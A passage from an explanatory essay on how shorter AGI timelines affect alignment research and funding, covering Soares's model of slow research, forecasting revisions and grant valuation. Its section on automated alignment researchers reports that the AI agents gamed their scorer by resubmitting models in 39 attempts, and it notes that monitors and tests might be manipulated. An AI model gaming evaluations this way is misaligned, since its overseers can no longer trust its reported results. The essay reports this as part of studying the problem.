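Forty researchers could finish in 25 years, with four on the long projects and 36 on the 900 person-years of divisible work. Four thousand researchers would also need 25 years, because adding people doesn't shorten the long projects. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer makes success impossible, even if all the divisible work, which is 90% of the total, is already done.

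Soares uses this to criticise a common defence of research that advances both AI capabilities and alignment. Supporters say the research is good on balance if alignment gains more. He replies that they are usually speeding up work that many people could do in parallel, which leaves less time for the slow work, which he thinks is mostly theoretical. His examples from other fields are general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, each of which he thinks needed someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. Sometimes a new generation has to grow up with flawed concepts before anyone can replace them. Studying how existing models behave is much easier to divide among many people.

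One commenter objected that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually hard to speed up. Engineers can divide their work far more easily, as rapid technological progress in wartime suggests. Another commenter replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. On this view, large teams will become useful once someone works out the right framework.

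A more basic objection is that people may never need a complete theory. One reader suggested that researchers might develop practical alignment methods good enough for the next generation of AI, then use that AI to improve the methods before building the generation after it. This works only if AI improves gradually enough and each generation really is trustworthy. If it works, Soares's 25-year projects may be unnecessary.

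Even someone who accepts his model needs to know which research is slow. Another commenter noted that people may have to do some of the faster work first to find out. It is also unclear from the model whether building AGI requires slow steps. If it does, alignment researchers who speed up only the divisible part of AI development would hardly bring AGI closer.

Soares's model fits MIRI's theoretical work, and perhaps Wentworth's, better than it fits the practical work at Google DeepMind. Shorter timelines can leave slow theoretical work with almost no chance of success, and hiring more people won't change that. For work that can be divided among more people, a larger budget might make up for several lost years.

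### When AI does the research

AI companies hope to escape these limits by having AI systems do much of the work. OpenAI's former Superalignment team set out in 2023 to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well current models can do one part of the job. Chen was a research fellow at Anthropic, where Kirchner works, and their automated researchers ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8.

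The automated researchers tried to train bad behaviour out of small open models. Chen and colleagues chose ten kinds of failure:

- sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user's false belief
- obeying harmful requests hidden in a jailbreak
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions smuggled into the data it is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
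- reward hacking, in which a model exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the target model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for the other researchers to build on. A monitoring model rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

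The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{old score}}$$

The program combined scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so a method couldn't win by doing well on just one. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the best methods achieved between 26% and 96% of the possible improvement, depending on the failure. The top method for every failure also improved the model's behaviour on a test the automated researchers had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

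Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Automated runs that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction.

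The contest was very uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea without seeing how it scored and couldn't revise it, while the automated researchers tried about 150 methods and kept the best. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved every safety test and passed the capability check, so the automated researchers only had to score above zero. Researchers at leading companies might have produced stronger ideas. The result is better evidence that AI can test ideas cheaply (about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person) than that it has better ideas.

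In a later test that was closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on that data achieved 65% of the possible improvement in an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, which covers only the ten chosen failures.

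All of these tasks come with a test of whether a method worked. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, and warn that the results may not extend to problems people find hard to judge, such as supervising AI that is smarter than its supervisors. In Soares's model, the automated researchers would do some of the 900 divisible person-years. If he is right, they could finish all of that work in a month and the slow projects would still take 25 years. The results are therefore a good reason to raise the conditional estimates for agendas on measurable failures, but a weak reason to raise them for MIRI's or Wentworth's theoretical work.

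Automated research could even make people too confident. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that many important alignment tasks are fuzzy and hard to check. AI systems doing them could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, even without trying to sabotage the work. Success estimates would then rise because of research that only looked convincing.

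Researchers on the Anthropic study confirmed that its automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. But Chen and colleagues note that their systems weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a system that tried harder to cheat might manipulate the tests themselves.

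AI is also likely to speed up its own development. In its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI (reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, November 2026).

AI may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Chen and colleagues expect that some serious failures will appear only when an AI works for days at a time, so each test of a remedy will be slow. Capabilities are usually easier to test. If AI makes an alignment programme three times as fast but cuts the time until AGI to a quarter, a programme that would have needed 20 of the 25 years available now needs almost seven years and has just over six. The research has gone better than planned and the deadline is much earlier, but AI caused both changes, so nobody could have had the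 faster research with the old deadline.

### When repeated revisions suggest a mistake

Some estimates fall several times in a row, which can look like a failure to learn. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* holds that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Carlsmith shows that this is too strict, because only the average of the possible new estimates, weighted by probability, has to equal the current one. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should expect the newspaper to raise that figure to 100%, but the 1% chance that it will drop to zero keeps the average at 99%.

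Katja Grace of AI Impacts gave Carlsmith an example that is closer to AI. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell you so. By your own estimate, then, there is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and raise your risk estimate to 10%, even though you will probably survive.

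Success estimates can behave the same way. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 70% chance of coming early and a 30% chance of coming late, and that alignment has a 10% chance of success if AI comes early and a 60% chance if it comes late. Her overall success estimate is 25%. If her probabilities for the dates are right, there is a 70% chance that timeline updates alone will eventually lower this estimate to 10%, and a 30% chance that they will raise it to 60%. If each of five revisions has an 80% chance of being a small fall and a 20% chance of being a larger rise, all five will be falls about a third of the time. If falls and rises are equally likely, this will happen only about 3% of the time.

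A careful forecaster should still think there is at most a 1-in-*x* chance that their probability for something will become *x* times as large. When an estimate of success falls, the chance of failure grows. A fall from 90% success to 50% multiplies the chance of failure by five, from 10% to 50%, so the forecaster should have thought it at most 20% likely. A fall from 55% to 40%, which would fit Wentworth's statements, multiplies the chance of failure by only 1.33, from 45% to 60%. The forecaster could have thought that change up to 75% likely, so it needs no special explanation.

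The limit applies to one person's estimates. If a hundred researchers all become more pessimistic after the same model release, they are reacting to the same surprise, so their agreement is weak evidence that they all reason badly.

A more useful check is whether the news was surprising. Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly, but he still became more worried when he used the new ones. He suspects this was a mistake, because he had already predicted the improvement. Researchers who attribute a large fall in their success estimate to a new model can check what they expected beforehand. If they already thought such a model was likely by that date, its release justifies only a small update to their timeline. Some of MIRI's staff had a better reason to revise, because GPT-4 had surprised them.

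A forecaster who finds such a mistake shouldn't keep the new estimate close to the old one just to look consistent. Carlsmith thinks it is better to say "oops" and move to the right number immediately. He also finds that his level of concern varies from day to day. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at a time, so their answer depends on which part they are thinking about. A fall of a few points may therefore have nothing to do with research setbacks or shorter timelines.

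## What the confusion does to prioritisation

Working out why a success estimate fell takes effort, and someone choosing what to work on today could reasonably skip it. An agenda with a 14% chance of success has that chance whether its experiments failed or its deadline moved earlier. The sum over arrival dates already accounts for both, so the current totals seem to be enough to make the choice.

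Most funders who hear that one agenda's prospects have dropped have to guess what this means for other agendas, for a faster version of the same one, and for next year's decisions. The right guess depends on why the estimate dropped. The history of the estimates adds nothing if a funder has to choose once among fixed projects and knows how much each would gain from the money, but few funders are in that position.

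### A deadline affects every slow agenda

In the worked calculation, the slow agenda's estimated chance of success fell from 33.4% to 14.3% when the AGI arrival dates moved earlier. Suppose the funder has two alternatives, also invented. A rival slow agenda has conditional estimates of 0%, 1%, 12%, 36% and 46% for the five arrival periods. A fast agenda has a 20% chance whenever AGI arrives, because its researchers expect to find out within two years whether their idea works. For simplicity, the funder backs whichever agenda is most likely to succeed.

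| | Before | If the slow agenda's experiments fail | If only the dates move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow agenda | 33.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Rival slow agenda | 29.9% | 29.9% | 12.1% |
| Fast agenda | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The funder should switch to the rival agenda after a failed experiment, but to the fast agenda if timelines shorten. A funder who mistakes shorter timelines for a research failure will move the money to the rival, which now has a worse chance of success than the agenda it replaces. A funder who makes the opposite mistake will give up on slow research altogether and accept a 20% chance when 29.9% was available.

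An earlier deadline also makes buying time more attractive. MIRI looked for better research after its setback in 2020, but in 2024 it tried to buy time. Suppose a policy moves five percentage points of probability from 2025–2030 to 2040–2060. With the original conditional estimates, this adds 1.9 points to the slow agenda's chance of success, about 1.8 to the rival's and nothing to the fast agenda's. If failed experiments have already cut all the slow agenda's conditional estimates by 57%, the same delay adds only 0.8 points to its chance.

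### Counting the deadline twice

A funder who takes the fall to 14.3% as bad news about the research will naturally think the figure doesn't yet account for the deadline. Slow research of this kind is mostly useful if AGI arrives after 2040, which has a 20% chance under the new timelines. So the funder multiplies 14.3% by 20% and gets 2.9%.

The 14.3% already includes those dates, so the result is a fifth of what it should be. Multiplying by 20% would make sense only if the funder had started from the chance of success given arrival after 2040. That chance is 44%, because the two late periods contribute 4.8 and 4.0 points to the total, and their sum of 8.8 points is divided by the 20% probability of late arrival. The other 5.5 points of the 14.3% come from earlier arrival, which the funder left out.

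This mistake is easy to make when one person produces an estimate and another uses it. A researcher who says "about 14%" may mean the average over all dates or the chance if AGI arrives in a particular decade, so the funder has to ask which.

### The chance of success is not the value of a grant

Funders also need to know how much their money would change the outcome. If a grant raises the conditional estimate for period *i* by Δ*s_i*, its value in points of success is

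$$\Delta S=\sum_i p_i\,\Delta s_i$$

Suppose a grant for more basic research on the slow agenda would add 0, 1, 5, 8 and 4 points across the five periods. It adds little if AGI comes early, because the extra work has no time to mature. It also adds less if AGI comes after 2060 than in the two decades before, because by then the researchers might well have succeeded without it. The grant is worth 5.0 points with the old dates and 3.3 with the new ones. The agenda's chance of success fell by 57% but the grant lost only 34% of its value, so a funder who cut the budget in line with the success estimate would cut too much.

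Suppose the same money could instead pay for a faster, less ambitious version of the agenda, which would add 0, 3, 6, 2 and 0 points. The last column of this table assumes that failed experiments reduce every gain by the same proportion as they reduce the agenda's chance of success.

| | Old dates | Earlier dates | Old dates, failed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda's chance of success | 33.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
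| Grant for basic research | 5.0 points | 3.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Grant for the faster version | 2.4 points | 3.5 points | 1.0 points |

When timelines shortened, the agenda's chance of success more than halved, but the grant for the faster version rose in value by almost half. It had been clearly worse than the grant for basic research and became slightly better. If the experiments had failed instead, basic research would still be the better grant, but both would be worth less and the funder should probably look elsewhere. The agenda's total chance of success is 14.3% in both cases, so the funder can't use it to decide which grant to make.

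### Work that nobody reconsiders

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive move both earlier and later, as Kokotajlo's did in 2025 and 2026. A funder who drops an agenda because of a forecast date should reconsider it when that date changes, but won't know to do so if the only recorded reason is "unlikely to succeed".

When a funder cuts an agenda because timelines have shortened, it can record how far the forecast would have to move back to reverse the cut. In the example with the three agendas, the slow agenda's estimate rises above the fast one's 20% again once the weights have moved about 30% of the way back to their old values. At that point, the chance of AGI by 2030 would have fallen from 50% to roughly 37%. If the agenda was cut because its experiments failed, the funder should instead record what result would change its mind, such as a new method that avoids the fault.

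In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used a computer model of spending on AI risk to estimate how much a funder gains by replanning when its timelines change. He compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, with the Metaculus forecast at the time, whose median was 2039. He measured results by the probability that AGI goes well, discounted for other risks. A funder who had been almost certain of the later dates, became convinced of the earlier ones and replanned improved the expected result by 40%. For the opposite change of mind, the gain was 20%. But when the funder's confidence in either timeline changed by less than ten percentage points, replanning gained almost nothing, so there is little reason to reallocate grants after every small change in the Metaculus forecast.

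The percentages depend on Cook's guesses about the inputs, and he was less confident in them than in his earlier results. His post is also inconsistent about which mistake is worse. According to the summary, people who had expected AGI too late gain more, but according to his analysis of the graphs, people who had wrongly been sure that AGI was near gain more.

Restarting a research agenda is harder than resuming its funding. Once a team has dispersed, as MIRI's agent foundations team did, a later funder has to find the people again and may have lost several years of a fifteen-year project. This is a reason to keep a small group going when only the timeline estimates have changed, since they may change back.

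### The case for concentrating on early arrival

People who avoid all these mistakes can still disagree about how much of their effort to aim at early arrival. The formula for a grant's value multiplies the probability of each period by what the money would add in that period, and people who agree about the probabilities may disagree about how much the money would add.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks most people in AI safety should focus on short timelines. He gives fully automated AI research about a 25% chance by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. He argues that if AI comes early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each matters more. They can also aim their work better, because today's companies and methods will probably still be relevant. He adds that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at late arrival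 transfers less well.

Early arrival is probably also more dangerous, so there is more risk to remove. For example, combining Kokotajlo's 2022 risk figures with Lifland's dates from the same year gives a median arrival of about 2042 among the cases that end in catastrophe, compared with about 2050 overall. Someone who cares mainly about preventing catastrophe should therefore plan for earlier dates than those in the overall forecast. If those early years pass without an arrival, there will still be time to make a new plan.

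One analyst who largely shares Greenblatt's dates put numbers on this argument. The analyst started with Greenblatt's rough view of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which is later than his dates for AI capabilities, and then weighted each period by a guess at how much more one person's work matters in it.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Share after weighting |
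|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The analyst applied these weights to a master's degree that would take up a policy worker's 2027 and 2028 and make them 40% more effective each year until 2036. Without the multipliers, the degree is just worthwhile, because the worker gives up 15 points of importance and gains 40% of 45, or 18. With them, the worker gives up 44 points and gains about 17. The multipliers are rough guesses adapted from a survey question about something slightly different, and the analyst says they may be totally wrong. But any multiplier above 1.2 for the years before 2029 makes the degree a bad choice.

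Multipliers like these can also cause double counting. The points that a grant adds in each period already reflect how much difference the money makes in that period. A funder who estimates those points and then triples the early ones because early arrival is neglected counts the neglect twice.

### Forethought's case for the middle years

The best-known recent argument against this focus is *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. It compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines leverage as a strategy's expected impact if a given scenario comes true, and leaves readers to judge how probable each scenario is.

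The note accepts that early arrival is more neglected and more dangerous, but later arrival gives people longer to recruit, save and learn. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, it would grow two- to sixfold between the end of 2027 and the end of 2035.

Forethought also asks how good the future would be if people did prevent AI from taking over. Including this changes the value of a grant that reduces the risk of takeover to

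$$\sum_i p_i\,\Delta s_i\,V_i$$

where *V_i* is the value of a future without takeover if AI arrives in period *i*. If AI comes very early, a handful of people could more easily use it to seize power. If it comes very late, authoritarian governments, China's above all, are likely to control more of the future. The middle scenario avoids the worst of both.

The newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives estimates from its two authors, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill. On their scale, 0 is the value of a future after an AI takeover and 1 is the value of the best achievable future.

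| AI research fully automated by end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 according to Taylor, and 54% more according to MacAskill. Anyone who could reduce the risk more if AI came in 2027 than if it came in 2035, by a margin greater than that percentage, should still concentrate on 2027. Forethought thinks this is plausibly true of experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately.

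Funders are probably less well placed to help if AI arrives early, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars until there are new organisations and researchers to use it. If AI arrives later, progress at the critical stage would also probably be slower, so funders might have time to pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research under human control. Forethought therefore concludes that work to prevent AI takeover has the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years, with direct work best suited to the early part of that range and funding to the later part.

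Forethought reaches a different answer for work that would improve a future without an AI takeover, such as preventing a coup by people with powerful AI. That work helps only if people avoid an AI takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely if AI comes late. For this work, it tentatively recommends planning for timelines of ten years or more.

The estimates are fragile. Taylor's value for 2035 is four times MacAskill's, and both say they could have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on a different day. They had expected later arrival to look better until they considered how much more influence China might have by then. The general claim that the value of success can vary with the date is better supported than any of the numbers. If the earlier grant example uses the 2045 values for everything after 2040, the faster version's lead over basic research grows from 8% to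 21% with Taylor's figures and to 11% with MacAskill's, so the choice stays the same with either set.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord objects to choosing between short and long timelines. Experts who have studied the same evidence still disagree, so he thinks everyone should have what he calls broad timelines. He gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gave only about a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term. He gave 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later.

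Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to write, publish and get widely read. He thinks there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. Someone who plans around a single early date would treat it as worthless. He makes the same case for founding research fields, training students and other work that grows over many years. One example is Giving What We Can, a community of donors he helped start in 2009, which now has more than 10,000 members.

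The disagreement between Ord and Greenblatt depends partly on how much extra weight early arrival deserves. Compare Ord's book with a project that helps immediately and does equal good whenever AI arrives. Without extra weight, the book is the better choice if it does at least 1.25 times as much good in the cases where it appears in time. If work matters three times as much in the first five years, the figure rises to

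$$\frac{0.2\times 3+0.8}{0.8}=1.75$$

Many slow projects might still be worth choosing. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times as good as their second best, and he guesses that a best option taking five to ten years would remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. Greenblatt's argument about transfer favours the immediate project, because it may do as much good as the book even if AI comes late.

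If AI arrives late, the work would also have to deal with a different situation. By 2035 there could be different leading companies, a different AI design and a Chinese chip industry that no longer depends on imports. Work tailored to today's companies may have lost much of its value by then. This makes Greenblatt's claim about transfer less convincing for research on current models than for training people, for example. Slow work might still be of some use if AI comes early, because an unfinished agenda could give AI researchers a direction and make them less dependent on their own judgement about which problems matter.

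Ord believes that governments and universities do too little to prepare for AI arriving early, and that people who specialise in AI risk may do too little to prepare for it arriving late. One of his readers disagreed about the specialists, arguing that early arrival calls for delaying AI, and that they put too little effort into delay and too much into alignment. Nobody seems to have measured the balance. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests analysing how much of the safety community's effort goes towards different timelines.

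### How fast to spend

Funders also choose how much of their money to spend now and how much to save. Cook and Corlouer (2022) built the model behind Cook's later figures for *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. It has a single funder, who each year can buy research, buy influence over AI developers, or leave the money to grow. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and preparedness determines the chance of success along an S-shaped curve. Early efforts barely raise the chance, efforts in the middle raise it quickly, and late ones add little again. The funder chooses the spending plan with the highest value of

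$$U=\int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt$$

Here *p(t)* is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*, and *Q(t)* is the chance of success if it does. The formula is the continuous form of the sum over arrival periods. It includes a discount *d* of 2% a year, mainly for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. The chance that AGI arrives too early for the research is counted only once, in *p(t)*.

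The table gives the approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty | Median AGI in 2030 | Median AGI in 2040 | Median AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

In the middle of this table, the best spending rate is 12%. It falls to about 8% if the problem turns out to be hard, but rises to about 30% if AGI turns out to be ten years closer. Both lower the chance of success, so a funder who confused them would change spending in the wrong direction. The S-shaped curve probably explains the difference. With decades to go, a funder facing a hard problem can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but with eight years to go it doesn't have time.

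Cook and Corlouer also considered a funder who expects AGI soon but saves money in case it comes late, because success looks hopeless if it comes early. In their model, this is rarely the better choice. The exceptions are mainly cases where the chance of success is very low now but would rise steeply after a few decades of preparation, and where the funder expects few other catastrophes in the meantime and either needs little influence or expects it to stay affordable. Some slow theoretical agendas fit this description, if their supporters are right about them.

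Cook guessed the default values for the model's roughly 40 inputs, sometimes after no more than five minutes' thought about each. The post gives the best rate for the hard case with AGI in 2050 as 5%, 6.5% and 9% in different places. The model also leaves out most research that other people would do anyway, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. Their estimate of the available money was soon out of date. About half of the $32.3 billion they counted in the effective altruism community belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the next month.

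A rival model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives much lower figures, with the best spending rate never exceeding 5% a year, even when AGI is expected very soon. Its author thinks the model supports spending somewhat faster on short timelines but stresses that it isn't correct either. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, though both models support spending sooner when the deadline is earlier.

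### What funders and laboratories do

Some funders now consider how soon projects will produce results when selecting them. Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) lists "Feasibility within Short AGI Timelines" among its criteria for grants. The institute's 2026 call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, keeps this criterion and gives priority to projects with concrete milestones and results in the next one to three years. Most grants in the call are between $30,000 and $100,000.

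The rule leaves room for longer projects, because a project can reach a milestone in three years without being finished. The call even covers whole-brain emulation, the attempt to copy a brain's workings into a computer. But an agenda that needs ten years of theory before it has anything to demonstrate would do badly, however good the theory. Foresight Institute doesn't give individual feedback to unsuccessful applicants, so researchers it turns down can't tell whether the reviewers doubted the idea or the schedule. If the schedule was the reason, and they or other funders take the rejection as a judgement on the idea, they will mistake a timing problem for a research failure.

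Google DeepMind applies a similar test to its own research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers powerful AI by 2030 plausible, so it concentrates on safety measures that developers can easily add to current training methods. The company wants to be able to put these measures in place quickly at any time. To make that possible, it doesn't require the approach to work for arbitrarily capable AI.

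*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes running fast and slow projects side by side, so that the best available result is ready whenever it is needed. The fast project fine-tunes an existing model to estimate the risk of carrying out a user's request, while the slow one aims for much stronger guarantees. A laboratory with this plan could respond to a change in timelines by moving people between the two projects without closing either.

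Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has one team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other teams work on particular subjects and hedge across different arrival dates. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026.

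Shorter timelines were one reason for the increase. Coefficient Giving also expects a lot of new money from other donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use it well. It thinks most of its work is worth doing even if timelines are long. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, shows that a funder can respond to shorter timelines by putting more money into research.

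*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from spring 2026, explains why a funder closed an open call for proposals. As timelines shortened, its staff spent more of their time finding founders for projects that nobody had proposed, which takes far more work per dollar than assessing applications. They would have preferred to do both. The post doesn't criticise the research that the call had attracted. It attributes the closure to shorter timelines and a shortage of staff, so either longer timelines or successful hiring would be grounds for reopening the call.
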